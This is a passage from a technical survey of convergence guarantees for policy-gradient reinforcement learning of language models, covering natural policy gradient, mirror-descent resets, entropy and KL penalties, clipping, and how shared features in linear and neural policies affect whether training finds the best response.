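Agarwal and colleagues prove a convergence rate for this update in general Markov decision processes with a discount factor γ, where each probability grows in proportion to exp(αA/(1 − γ)). If each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and the policy starts out uniform over K actions, the gap after T steps is at most

log K / (αT) + 1 / ((1 − γ)²T).

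A learning rate of at least (1 − γ)² log K makes the first term no larger than the second. The method then finds an ε-optimal policy within

2 / ((1 − γ)²ε) steps.

The number of states does not appear in this bound, and the number of actions affects only the required learning rate, through its logarithm.

The proof starts from the performance difference lemma, which expresses the gap as a sum of advantages along the optimal policy's path. Under this update, an action's advantage is proportional to the sum of log Z and the log of the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. Averaging the log ratio over the optimal policy's actions gives the step's reduction in the KL divergence from the optimal policy to the current one. These reductions can't add up to more than the initial divergence, which is at most log K. Log Z is at most a constant times the step's improvement in value,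 and the total improvement is bounded too. Since the gaps have a bounded sum and never grow, the last one must be small after many steps.

The mismatch coefficient M also disappears, because F⁺ cancels the factor for how often the policy visits each state. The logits in a rarely visited state therefore move at a rate set by their advantages. On the earlier chain with H = 1,000, where the ordinary gradient had a norm below 10⁻¹¹⁹, the bound guarantees a value within 10 of the optimum after about 200,000 steps. But this requires the exact advantages in states that the policy almost never reaches, and an agent that learns only from its own attempts doesn't have them.

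### The mirror descent path

With whole responses as actions, natural policy gradient is the same as mirror descent. Each round of mirror descent replaces the policy π_t with the one that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_t).

Here 1/η takes the place of the KL coefficient β, so a small η means a strong penalty. The solution multiplies each probability by exp(ηr) and rescales. Multiplying by exp(ηA) gives the same policy, because the reward and the advantage differ by the same amount for all responses to a prompt. After t rounds from a base policy π₀,

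π_t(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(tη r(x, y)).

A short argument bounds the remaining gap. For one prompt, let s = tη and let φ(s) be the logarithm of the average of exp(s·r) over the base policy's responses. The slope of φ is the expected reward J at that point on the path. This slope never falls, because its own derivative is the reward variance. Since φ starts at zero, φ(s) is at most s·J. If the base policy gives an optimal response with probability p₀, and that response has reward r*, the average is at least p₀ exp(s·r*). So φ(s) is also at least s·r* − log(1/p₀). Together,

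r* − J ≤ log(1/p₀) / (ηt).

Averaging over prompts gives the bound that Huang and colleagues use,

J* − J(π_t) ≤ log C / (ηt),

where C is the base policy's coverage number.

If the base policy succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, log C is 6.9. With η = 1, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 after 70 rounds. Binary rewards require fewer rounds, because each round multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7, so the success rate reaches 90% within 10 rounds. A base policy that succeeds once in a million attempts needs 17 rounds. The same drop in the base policy's success rate made gradient flow on plain expected reward about a thousand times slower.

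The path also avoids coverage collapse. In the previous section's example with a near-best response and ε = 0.001, mirror descent with η = 1 reaches the target after 463 rounds, and the best response becomes more probable in every round. Plain gradient ascent needs at least 4 × 10²⁵ steps.

For 50,000¹⁰ (about 10⁴⁷) possible responses and a uniform start, the mirror descent bound gives about 10,800 rounds for a gap of 0.01, compared with 5 × 10⁹⁶ steps for softmax gradient ascent. However, the bound counts ideal updates and leaves out the work of computing them. Each update changes the probability of all 10⁴⁷ responses according to their rewards, so it requires the reward of every response, which is already enough information to identify the best one.

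### Bonuses for entropy

An entropy bonus with coefficient τ doesn't make the objective concave, but it changes how fast plain gradient ascent converges. For a tabular policy and one prompt, the gradient of the objective with the bonus is F(r − τθ), where r is the vector of rewards. It therefore pushes τθ towards r. Mei and colleagues prove that each step multiplies the distance between the two, ignoring any constant added to all logits, by at most

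1 − τα · (smallest probability of any response).

The best policy under the bonus is softmax(r/τ), which gives every response a positive probability. The smallest probability therefore stays above some positive constant throughout training, and the distance to the best policy shrinks geometrically. Without the bonus, the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/t.

The constant depends on the least likely response, however bad that response is. With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and τ = 0.1, the optimum gives the worst response a probability of 0.00009. Even at the largest learning rate the theorem allows, α = 10, it guarantees only that the distance halves in about 7,700 steps.

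Moreover, the policy converges to softmax(r/τ), which does not maximise the expected reward. In this example its expected reward is 0.973, so the bias is 0.027. Reducing τ to 0.05 lowers the bias to 0.012 but raises the guaranteed halving time to about 52 million steps. In general, Cen and Chi bound the bias for a single decision among K responses by τ log K.

Mei and colleagues consider two ways to remove the bias. The first is to train with the bonus until the best response is at least as probable as any other, and then switch the bonus off. From then on, the best response can't lose probability. The stage with the bonus takes on the order of exp(1/τ) · log((τ + 1)/Δ) steps, where Δ is the difference between the two highest rewards, which a developer usually doesn't know. The factor exp(1/τ) is about 22,000 for τ = 0.1 and 5 × 10⁸ for τ = 0.05. A large τ makes this stage short but leaves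 the policy almost uniform, so the best response has a probability close to 1/K when the stage without the bonus starts. The second way is to reduce τ gradually. Their proof for this method is incomplete, because the smallest probability then tends to zero and the contraction argument no longer holds.

Agarwal and colleagues analyse a stronger bonus, proportional to the average of log π(a | s) over all states and actions. Apart from a constant, this is a KL penalty averaged over the uniform policy's actions instead of the current policy's, so it grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. At any nearly stationary point, every action with a positive advantage then has a probability of at least 1/(2K), where K is the number of actions. The number of steps required is polynomial, but it grows with the square of both K and the number of states.

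The choice of update affects convergence more than the entropy bonus does. Cen and Chi report that natural policy gradient with step size α and entropy weight τ converges geometrically at a rate of 1 − ατ, which does not depend on the smallest probability the policy assigns to a response. For a single prompt and α = 1/τ, it reaches the optimal policy, softmax(r/τ), in one step.

For a language model, entropy is also the wrong thing to preserve. The entropy bonus pulls the policy toward softmax(r/τ), which doesn't depend on the pretrained model, and so away from what the model has learned. A KL penalty to the pretrained model avoids this. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) studies natural policy gradient with such a penalty and a tabular policy. With exact gradients, the logits move in a straight line to the optimum,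 and the remaining distance is multiplied by 1 − αβ at each step. The penalty still biases the optimum. If the reference policy succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the best penalised policy reaches a 90% success rate only if β is at most 0.11.

The paper uses this simple model to predict that training should improve with more momentum, which means averaging each update over more past gradients. In a test on the language model Qwen2.5-32B, more momentum improved mean validation accuracy by nearly 2 percentage points.

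### Moving the reference policy

Solving t rounds of mirror descent exactly with parameter η gives the same policy as solving one round exactly with parameter tη and the original reference, so in theory the reference never needs to move. In practice, an optimiser has to find that policy by gradient ascent, and a weak penalty to a distant reference does not remove the plateaus.

Huang and colleagues therefore propose taking many short rounds, in a procedure they call Approximate Policy Mirror Descent (APMD).

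1. Start from the base model and choose η and a number of rounds T.
2. At the start of each round, make the current policy π_t the reference. The target for the round is the policy proportional to π_t exp(ηr).
3. Run an inner loop of training steps that brings the policy close to the target.
4. Start the next round from the resulting policy.

With resets, the penalty can stay strong because each round's target is close to its reference. In the earlier example, a fixed reference required the coefficient β to be no more than about 2.2ε. With resets, β can be a constant, and reaching a smaller gap requires more rounds instead of a weaker penalty.

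Their Theorem 3.1 specifies how close to the target each round must finish. If the KL divergence from the new policy to the target is at most

1 / (64 · C · T² · log(eT))

in every round, the final gap is at most log(2C)/(ηT), nearly the same as for exact mirror descent. In addition, for most prompts, every policy along the way gives an optimal response at least half as often as the base model. The theorem makes no assumption about the architecture.

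With C = 1,000, η = 1 and a target gap of 0.1, the procedure needs 77 rounds, and each round must end within 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its target. The guarantee about optimal responses then covers at least 78% of prompts.

Part of this strictness is unavoidable, because this KL divergence increases very little when a rare response is lost. If the target gives the optimal response with probability 0.001, losing that response entirely adds only about 0.001 to the divergence. The tolerance must therefore be below 1/C to rule out losing the optimal response in a single round, and lower still because small losses accumulate over many rounds.

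### How a strong penalty improves the landscape

The theorem does not establish whether gradient ascent can meet the tolerance. Huang and colleagues prove that it can when the policy is linear softmax and the reward is also linear in the features, r = φ · θ*. The target is then also a linear softmax policy, with weights θ_t + ηθ*.

Their algorithm, PPO-NoClip, starts each round by drawing a batch of prompts and sampling one response to each from the current policy π_t. It then takes many gradient steps on this batch to maximise the reward minus the KL penalty. These steps gradually move the policy π away from π_t, which generated the samples, so the algorithm multiplies each sample's contribution by the importance weight π(y | x)/π_t(y | x).

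The objective for each round is still non-concave, but it satisfies a local version of the tangent inequality:

gap to the target's value ≤ ½ · R · ∇J_η(θ) · (θ_t + ηθ* − θ).

Here J_η is the round's penalised objective, and R is the maximum, over all responses, of the target's probability divided by the current policy's. For a concave function, the factor in front would be 1. If R is moderate and the weights are not far from the target's, a small gradient still implies a small gap.

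The inequality holds because the gap is 1/η times the KL divergence from the current policy to the target, while the slope towards the target, on the right-hand side, is 1/η times the variance of log(target/current) over the current policy's responses. At the start of a round this logarithm is ηr plus a constant, so the slope is η times the reward variance. The divergence can exceed half the variance only if the target favours responses that the current policy rarely gives, and R limits by how much.

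A strong penalty limits R. Let B be the length of the longest feature vector times the length of θ*. During the inner loop, R is at most exp(4ηB), and no importance weight exceeds exp(8ηB). With η = 1/B, these limits are about 55 and 3,000, regardless of the number of possible responses. With B = 1 and the weak penalty that a fixed reference required at ε = 0.001, the limit on R would be about e¹⁸⁰⁰, which is too large to be useful.

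Leaving out logarithmic factors, the total number of gradient steps is of the order of

C · B³ / ε³,

and the number of sampled responses is larger by a factor of d, the number of trainable weights. For C = 1,000, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is a million steps, before the constants that the notation hides. With a million weights it is 10¹² responses. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, for comparison, used 31,000 prompts.

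As ε shrinks in the coverage collapse example, the number of steps that plain gradient ascent needs grows exponentially in 1/√ε, while the number that PPO-NoClip needs grows in proportion to 1/ε³. At ε = 0.01 the exponential bound is still tiny, so the theory doesn't prove that PPO-NoClip is faster there. In the simulation where REINFORCE took 7,364 steps, the version with a reset every 100 steps converged faster, and its coverage kept improving.

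The number of steps is proportional to C, but the number of rounds depends only on log C. The rest of the computation comes from the precision each round requires. Sampling a fresh batch at every inner step removes the importance weights, but the penalty must still be strong because the inequality still contains R.

### What clipping contributes

PPO introduced clipping as an alternative to a KL penalty. In the analysis by Huang and colleagues, clipping instead limits how much a few samples with very large importance weights can distort the estimated objective. The necessary batch size therefore depends on the chosen thresholds and not on the largest weight that occurs. Clipping alone doesn't define a nearby target or make the objective easier to climb.

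Clipping brings no theoretical benefit for linear softmax policies, because the penalty already limits the weights. The penalty isn't guaranteed to limit a neural network's weights, so clipping may help there. The result for this case covers general policy classes, but it assumes that the inner loop finds a nearly optimal policy for the clipped objective. Clipping could make such a policy harder to find, because it adds kinks to the objective.

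The proof uses the narrowest interval that leaves the target unclipped. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and η = 1, this interval lets importance weights range from 0.14 to 7.4. A stronger penalty brings the target closer and allows a narrower interval, so the paper suggests tuning the penalty and the interval together.

### Rounds with a convex objective

Another family of methods avoids maximising expected reward within each round. The target satisfies

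(1/η) log( target(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ) = r(x, y) − b(x),

where b(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt. Training can therefore fit log-ratios to rewards by least squares. REBEL does this for pairs of responses, which cancels b(x). For a linear softmax policy the difference between two log-probabilities is linear in the weights, so the squared error is a convex function and the non-concavity disappears from the inner problem.

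Huang and colleagues prove that a version of REBEL that draws both responses from the current policy needs on the order of C · B³/ε³ steps and about as many samples, without the factor of d. Moonshot trained its Kimi models with a related method that replaces b(x) with the average reward. This objective is also convex for linear softmax policies, but its minimum lies too close to the reference policy. Controlling that bias requires a stronger penalty and more rounds, and raises the dependence on ε to 1/ε^3.5.

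The difficulty remains even without the non-concavity. The squared error is an average over the current policy's responses, so an error on a rare good response barely affects it. The fit must therefore be more accurate when C is large, just as the KL tolerance must be smaller.

### Removing the pull of bad responses

*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) changes the policy gradient without a penalty or a preconditioner. It addresses the trap from the previous section, in which bad responses keep the advantage of a dominant mediocre response positive. The method multiplies each response's term in the gradient by a weight between 0 and 1 that increases with the product of the response's advantage and −log π(y). Rare bad responses get a weight near zero, so they no longer strengthen the mediocre one.

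In the limiting version, which drops all terms with a negative advantage, the time to leave the trap under gradient flow is at most

(4K / (Δq)) · log(π(mediocre)/π(best)),

where q is the initial probability of all responses other than the mediocre one and Δ is the best response's lead in reward over the mediocre one. The bound applies when the policy is close enough to deterministic and the best response has a probability of at least q/K. It covers the time until the best response catches up or the policy leaves this region.

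This still includes the factor 1/q, although the paper describes it as logarithmic, so a policy ten times closer to deterministic can still take about ten times as long to escape. Near the trap, the method moves at roughly the speed plain gradient flow would have if the bad responses did not exist. It prevents the best response from losing probability along the way, but it does not remove the plateau. In the example with more than 7,000 steps, it escaped much faster.

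The guarantee holds only for tabular policies. Mei and Osband give a counterexample in which one parameter sets the probability p of an action in two equally likely situations. The action earns 10 in one and −100 in the other, so p should be zero. Plain gradient ascent moves p towards zero, but the limiting version discards the large negative term and settles at p = 1/11, with an expected reward of about −4.

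They also trained a small neural network on MNIST after first teaching it to answer every image with the same wrong digit. The altered gradient recovered equally well however long that earlier training lasted, while plain policy gradient did worse the longer it lasted. This is encouraging, but it doesn't test the mechanism in the theorem, because each answer earned a reward of either 0 or 1, so no image had a mediocre answer for the network to get stuck on.

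### Approximating the updates in a neural network

The Fisher matrix of a network with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Agarwal and colleagues describe an equivalent regression, which finds the weight change w for which w · ∇ log π(y | x) best matches the advantages, on average over the policy's own responses. A tabular policy can match the advantages exactly, but in a network the responses share weights, so some error remains even with unlimited data, and the guarantees include extra terms for it. Sampling also adds noise. The sampled tabular update in the paper by Wang and colleagues divides each reward by the response's probability, so the reward for a correct response with a probability of 0.001 is multiplied by 1,000.

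Resets take little computation by comparison, since they require only a fresh copy of the weights from time to time. Huang and colleagues report that the developers of ProRL, a recipe for long training runs, reset the reference periodically because they found that the penalty for diverging from a fixed reference could come to dominate the objective and slow the updates. DeepSeek's training procedures also replace the reference.

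The accuracy within each round is much harder to achieve. Common recipes take one to four gradient steps before drawing new samples, and many omit the penalty. This is far from solving each round to within a divergence of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is too small to measure with a realistic number of samples. A network may also be unable to represent the target, in which case extra steps won't reach it.

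## Tabular and linear policies: what they simplify and what it costs

Most proofs that training succeeds concern tabular policies, which give every complete response to every prompt its own free logit. Nobody could store such a policy for text, because a single prompt can need 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ logits, while a very large network has only about a trillion weights. Linear softmax policies resemble networks more closely because their responses share weights, but this sharing can prevent gradient ascent from ever reaching the best response, depending on the features and the starting point.

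### One logit for every response

A tabular policy can represent any distribution that gives every response a positive probability. It also defines a probability for each next token. The token's logit is the logarithm of the sum of exp(θ(y)) over all responses y that begin with the current prefix followed by that token. Razin and colleagues therefore treat tabular policies as a special case of policies that produce one token at a time.

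Theorists choose tabular policies because no other response can then cancel a good response's entry in the gradient, so a proof of fast training only has to follow that one response. *Small steps no more* also uses tabular policies to prove convergence at any constant learning rate, as do Huang and colleagues in their theorem on coverage collapse.

Theorem 2 of Razin and colleagues illustrates what the assumption makes possible. It compares how long gradient flow takes with two different reward models to raise the true expected reward on one training prompt by a chosen amount γ. For every initial policy, this takes arbitrarily long with some perfectly accurate reward model, but at most a constant times 1/p₀ with some almost completely inaccurate one. The quantity p₀ is the initial probability of some response whose true reward exceeds the starting average by more than γ.

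The part of the theorem about slow training doesn't require a tabular policy. A reward model can rank all responses correctly and still give almost equal rewards to the ones the policy is likely to produce. The reward variance is then close to zero, which makes training slow for neural networks too.

The fast half of the theorem does need a tabular policy, as a simple case shows. Suppose the inaccurate reward model gives one good response a reward of 1 and all the others 0. If the true rewards all differ, it correctly ranks only pairs that include the good response. There are K − 1 such pairs out of K(K − 1)/2 among K responses, so its accuracy is at most 2/K, the figure in the theorem. Let p be the good response's probability and p₀ its initial value. The good response's logit rises at the rate p(1 − p) and every other logit falls, so p grows at a rate of at least p²(1 − p)² and reaches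 one half within 4/p₀ units of time. In a network, the same update could also raise the logits of other responses, perhaps by more, and the argument would then fail.

The detailed version of the theorem shows that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so the theorem does not imply that accurate reward models train policies poorly. Accuracy matters more in best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there.

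The upper bound on the faster run can also be very large. If a response has 1,000 tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, p₀ is about 10⁻⁴⁶, so the bound is about 10⁴⁶ units of time. The theorem proves that one reward model can train a policy much faster than another, but not that either would work in practice.

### What separate logits leave out

Times like 10⁴⁶ arise because a tabular policy learns nothing about one response from another. Suppose a prompt has 10⁵⁰ equally likely responses and 1% of them are correct. Under gradient flow, a tabular policy takes about 10⁵⁰ units of time to raise its success rate from 1% to 50%, because it must raise 10⁴⁸ logits separately. If instead a single weight sets the logit of every correct response and the other logits stay at zero, the same improvement takes about 108 units.

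Tabular policies also don't generalise to new prompts, whereas real models do. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, rewards on unseen test prompts were nearly identical to those on the training prompts.

Shared weights can also cause interference between prompts. Suppose two yes-or-no prompts are equally common, the correct answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other, and a single weight w sets the logit difference between "yes" and "no" on both. The expected reward is then (σ(w) + σ(−w))/2, which is 0.5 for every w. A tabular policy would solve both prompts because it treats each as a separate problem, so a theorem about one prompt can ignore the others without losing anything. With shared weights, a single-prompt theorem omits all interference between prompts, which Shang and colleagues list among the limitations of their own analysis.

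The tabular assumption also removes the token structure of responses. It treats two solutions that differ by one comma as no more related than any other two responses. In a language model, all responses that begin with the same token depend on that token's probability, so making one of them more likely tends to make the others more likely.

### How responses influence one another

Write φ(y) for the feature vector of a response y in a linear softmax policy, so that its logit is φ(y) · θ. The gradient of J for one prompt is the sum of π(y)A(y)φ(y) over all responses. Under gradient flow, the logit of y therefore changes at the rate

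π(y) A(y) ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(y′) A(y′) (φ(y′) · φ(y)),

where the sum runs over all other responses y′. Shang and colleagues use this formula to study which responses gain probability. The first term is the response's own contribution, as in a tabular policy. The sum contains the effects of other responses, which depend on how similar their features are. If all feature vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, every product in the sum is zero and the policy behaves like a tabular one.

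The formula lets us predict which errors in a reward function are harmless. Expected reward never falls under gradient flow, so a response whose reward is below the initial average has a negative advantage throughout training, and its own term always lowers its logit. It can gain probability only if better responses have similar features and raise its logit. A wrong reward for such a response therefore usually does little damage, unless the response is actually the best one.

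The features also limit which policies are possible. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three responses with rewards 3, 2 and 1 have the features (3, 4), (5, 6) and (1, 2). The best response's features are the average of the other two, so its logit is always the average of theirs. Its probability therefore can't exceed one third for any weights, so changing the reward model or optimiser can't raise this limit.

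### A bad start that no learning rate can fix

Gradient ascent can also miss an optimum that the policy can represent. Lin and colleagues prove that, for three responses with two features each, some initial weights prevent gradient ascent from converging to the best response at any constant learning rate, even with exact gradients. Their proof covers, for example, the initial weights (−0.6, 0.1), which give the probabilities in this table.

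| Response | Reward | Features | Initial probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 12 | (8, 0) | 0.01 |
| Middle | 8 | (2, 5) | 0.59 |
| Worst | 4 | (2, 1) | 0.40 |

The weights (1, 0) would give the best response a probability of 0.995, so a nearly optimal policy is not far away. To see why training doesn't find it, consider the logit of the best response minus that of the worst. Under gradient flow this difference changes at the rate

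37 · π(best)A(best) − 4 · π(middle)A(middle).

At the start, the first term is 2.0 and the second is 3.7, so the best response becomes less likely relative to the worst. The middle response differs from the worst only in its second feature, so training favours the middle response by raising the second weight. That also raises the worst response's logit, but not the best one's, whose second feature is zero.

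The middle response keeps becoming more probable relative to the worst, and the best response never becomes more than about a fortieth as probable as the worst. The expected reward equals 8 + 4π(best) − 4π(worst), so it stays below 8 because π(best) is always smaller than π(worst). A tabular policy with the same rewards and initial probabilities would eventually reach 12.

### Why a perfect fit to the rewards is not enough

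Earlier theoretical work judged features by their approximation error, the smallest distance between the true rewards and any linear function of the features. Bounds for natural policy gradient typically add this error to the error from incomplete training. They therefore guarantee a good policy when the approximation error is small, but not when it is large.

The approximation error is zero in the three-response example, because each reward equals 1.5 times the first feature plus the second. Agarwal and colleagues had left open whether zero approximation error guarantees that ordinary gradient ascent succeeds. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar three-response instance to show that it doesn't.

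A large approximation error does not always cause failure either. Mei, Dai and colleagues took four responses with rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6 and gave them the same four feature vectors in different orders.

| Features, from best to worst response | Approximation error | Gradient ascent | Natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −2), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 0) | 14.2 | reaches 9 from every start | reaches 9 |
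| (0, −2), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (2, 0) | 14.3 | can get stuck at 8 | reaches 9 |
| (−1, 0), (0, −2), (0, 1), (2, 0) | 14.6 | reached 9 in a simulation | gets stuck at 8 |

All three errors are far larger than 3, the largest possible gap in expected reward, so the usual bound guarantees nothing. The errors are also almost equal, although the outcomes differ.

Mei and colleagues show that natural policy gradient converges to the optimum from every starting point if and only if the least-squares fit of the rewards to the features gives the best response the highest value. In the last row, the fitted rewards are −0.6, 3.6, −1.8 and 1.2, so every update raises the second-best response's logit the most. When the condition holds, the gap shrinks geometrically. In a simulation of the first row with a learning rate of 0.2, natural policy gradient needed 85 steps, while ordinary gradient ascent ran for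 8.5 million.

Their version of the method fits the rewards of all responses with equal weight, whereas the version in the previous section weights responses by their current probabilities. Only the probability-weighted fit is feasible for text, because we can estimate it by sampling from the policy.

### Features that preserve the order of rewards

Mei and colleagues propose a condition for ordinary gradient ascent that depends only on the order of the rewards. Some weight vector w must produce logits that rank the responses in the same order as the rewards. In the first row of the table, w = (−1, −1) does this, with logits of 2, 1, −1 and −2. In the second row, no weight vector does.

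Ordering helps because the slope of J in the direction w is the covariance, under the current policy, between the logits from w and the rewards. If both rank the responses in the same order, the covariance is positive, so J always increases in the direction w and has no stationary points at finite weights. The weights can still go to infinity in a direction that favours an inferior response, as happens in the example with rewards of 12, 8 and 4, where the ordering condition holds.

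Mei and colleagues therefore added a second condition, that each feature vector has a larger dot product with itself than with any other response's feature vector. According to their Theorem 1, the two conditions together guarantee convergence from every starting point. They later found a counterexample, which Lin and colleagues report. Three responses with rewards 1, 0.5 and 0 and feature vectors (0, −1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0) satisfy both conditions, but gradient ascent can still fail.

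Lin and colleagues replace the second condition. For three responses numbered from best to worst, they require

(φ₂ − φ₃) · (φ₁ − φ₃) > 0.

In other words, a change in the weights that favours the middle response over the worst must also favour the best over the worst. The product is −4 in the example with rewards of 12, 8 and 4, and −0.2 in the counterexample. If the ordering condition holds and this product is negative, training fails from at least one starting point.

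With more responses, the requirement covers every response i and every pair of responses j and k that are both worse than i, where j and k may be the same. If φ* is the best response's feature vector, then

(φᵢ − φⱼ) · (φ* − φₖ)

must never be negative, and it must be positive when i is the best response or when j and k are the same. If the rewards are also all different and the features preserve their order, gradient ascent with a small enough learning rate reaches the optimum from every start. Tabular policies meet all the conditions on features automatically. The result extends to sampled rewards, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. As in the tabular theorems, the constant depends on the lowest probability that the best response has during training, so the time can still be enormous.

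These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. Mei and colleagues ran gradient ascent on six responses whose features could not preserve the order of the rewards, and the policy still converged to the best response. Checking the conditions is also impractical for language models. With 100 responses, there are already 328,350 products to check, and a language model has far more responses than anyone could list. A network's features also change during training unless its earlier layers are frozen. The results are therefore more useful for explaining how shared weights can make training fail than for proving that a particular model will succeed.

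### When a mediocre response helps the best one

A tabular policy can put so much probability on a mediocre response that it almost stops producing the best one, which delays learning. Shang and colleagues show that shared features can make this delay worse or remove it.

If the best and mediocre responses have feature vectors with a negative dot product, raising the mediocre response's logit lowers the best one's. The proved lower bound on training time then grows slightly faster as the best response's initial probability p₀ shrinks, with the exponent of 1/p₀ rising from 14/13 to as much as 15/13. For some starting points, the policy never exceeds the mediocre reward, even though some weights would give the best response a probability arbitrarily close to 1.

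A positive dot product can have the opposite effect. While the mediocre response has a positive advantage, raising its logit also raises the best response's logit. Once expected reward exceeds the mediocre response's reward, that advantage becomes negative, and lowering the mediocre response's logit tends to lower the best response's too. Shang and colleagues prove that training still converges to the best response if the dot product is larger than the mediocre vector's squared length but smaller than the best vector's, assuming the best vector is less than ten times as long as the mediocre one. Under these conditions, the best response's probability never falls, and training takes at most a constant times 1/p₀.

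In the simulations, the best response had a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.05, while the mediocre one had a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 0.5. When the feature vectors were at right angles, the policy stalled at the mediocre response. The attraction to that response was stronger at 135 degrees. At 45 degrees it was mild, and the policy went on to give the best response a high probability.

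Similarity between responses can also reverse the effect of a wrong reward. For a tabular policy, giving the mediocre response a low reward can speed up training by keeping the policy away from it. But if the mediocre and best responses are similar enough, the low reward pushes both logits down, and the best response never becomes the more probable of the two. Training then succeeds only if the mediocre response gets partial credit. This may be why partial credit helped in some of the language-model experiments and hurt in others, but Shang and colleagues did not measure how similar the responses were in those models.

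### Do the predictions hold for real models?

Razin et al. and Shang et al. both argue that their conclusions apply to real language models, because their experiments show the predicted trends. For example, Razin et al. prove for tabular policies (Theorem 3) that which of two reward models is better can depend on the initial policy. In their experiments with four public reward models, the one that produced the highest true reward varied with the initial policy, and the most accurate one was not necessarily the best.

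This agrees with the theorem but is weak evidence for the tabular part of the theory. Reward variance depends on the policy in any architecture, and the proof that low variance slows training also covers neural networks. The experiments don't test the upper bound of 1/p₀, which is the part that requires separate logits.

Shang and colleagues tested their linear theory harder by using it to design a new measure of reward-model quality. Standard ranking accuracy is the share of examples in which a reward model scores the preferred response above all the rejected ones. According to the theory, a response that scores below the policy's average reward rarely gains probability. Their "harm-aware" accuracy therefore ignores a wrong ranking if all the rejected responses score below that average. Another variant gives more weight to examples whose responses are probable under the policy, because probability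 multiplies each response's effect on the gradient.

The researchers trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters: two Llama models, one OLMo and one Qwen. They trained each on UltraFeedback prompts with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. ArmoRM again served as the true reward. For each language model, they then calculated the rank correlation between each measure of accuracy and the gain in true reward.

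Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than standard accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by it usually lost less true reward. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 for every measure and was sometimes negative. Weighting by probability did not consistently help. With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation below about 0.56 is not significantly different from zero at the 5% level, so no single result is convincing. The similar trends with a different set of prompts, a different true reward and a GPT model as the judge are more persuasive.

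The low correlations may not be due to the linear assumption. All these measures use only the order of the preferred and rejected responses, so they contain little information about how much better one response is than another. The test examples may also differ from what the policy writes. The measures predicted the gains markedly less well when Shang and colleagues calculated them on a public benchmark instead of the training prompts. The weighted measures also used an average probability per token instead of the probability of the whole response, partly to avoid a bias against long responses. The failure of the weighted measures is therefore only weak evidence against the theory's claim that improbable responses have little effect on training.

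## Results for neural networks and autoregressive models

Proofs that analyse each response's logit separately do not apply to neural networks, but researchers have proved convergence for several kinds of policy with shared parameters. Each proof relies on a restriction that limits the effects of sharing, such as extreme width, frozen layers or a highly symmetric task.

### Natural policy gradient with an imperfect fit

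In a network, the least-squares fit to the advantages that natural policy gradient uses is usually imperfect. Agarwal and colleagues bound the loss that results. With two actions per state and a discount factor γ, the gap after T steps is at most of the order of

1 / ((1 − γ)√T) + √( (κ · e_stat + M · e_approx) / (1 − γ)³ ).

The first term is the optimisation error, which remains even if every fit is perfect. It shrinks as 1/√T, slower than the 1/T rate in the tabular case. The estimation error e_stat comes from fitting the advantages from limited samples, and it goes to zero as the number of samples grows. The approximation error e_approx is the average squared error of the best fit the policy class allows, and taking more samples or steps does not reduce it.

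The factors κ and M account for distribution shift. The fit minimises the error over the states in the training data, but the gap depends on the error in the states that the optimal policy visits. For a linear softmax policy, starting states can be chosen without knowing the optimal policy so that κ is at most on the order of the number of features. M is the mismatch coefficient from the earlier convergence proofs, and keeping it small does require knowing the optimal policy.

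M drops out of the bound for tabular policies, where the fit is exact, but it remains here, and for a language model it can be huge. Suppose the correct response has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9. The model then gets the first 99 tokens right about once in 34,000 attempts, so M is at least 34,000 if training uses only the model's own responses. An average squared error of 0.0001 adds about 1.8 to the bound, which is more than the range of a right-or-wrong reward.

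Treating the whole response as one action makes M equal to 1, but the difficulty then applies to responses instead of prefixes. If the best response has a probability of one in a million, the error on that response can be 10 while the average squared error is still only 0.0001. A developer can measure the fit on responses a model produces, but not on an optimal policy's responses, because no one has that policy.

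The bound still improves on older guarantees for approximate dynamic programming, which depend on the largest error in any state, because supervised learning controls only the average error. If the features can represent the values of every policy exactly, e_approx is zero and M drops out, but no one has proved that a language model's features can do this.

### Very wide networks

One way to control the approximation error is to make the network extremely wide. An extension of the earlier two-weight example shows why this helps. Let the logit difference between two responses be

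z = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₘbₘ) / √m,

where every weight starts at 1 or −1 at random. If m is a million and each weight moves by 0.005 in the direction that raises z, then z rises by 10. That is enough to take the success rate from 0.7% to 99.3%. The products of two changes, which make z non-linear in the weights, contribute only about 0.00003. The saddle point at zero still exists, but it is about 1,400 units away from the start, and training moves the weights only about 7 units.

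In *Neural Policy Gradient Methods*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2019) use this near-linearity to prove that natural policy gradient with a wide two-layer network converges to a globally optimal policy. The optimality gap shrinks like 1/√T, apart from errors that vanish as the width grows. *Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result for a variant of PPO by treating it as mirror descent. Both proofs assume that the nearly linear network can represent the relevant value functions and that ratios similar to M stay bounded.

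Near-linearity makes the network behave like a linear softmax policy. Expected reward is still non-concave, and plain gradient ascent can still fail, as the previous section showed. The network also can't learn new features, because its hidden layers barely change, so it has to solve the task with the random features it started with. A pretrained model starts with much better features, but these theorems don't cover training that starts from pretrained weights.

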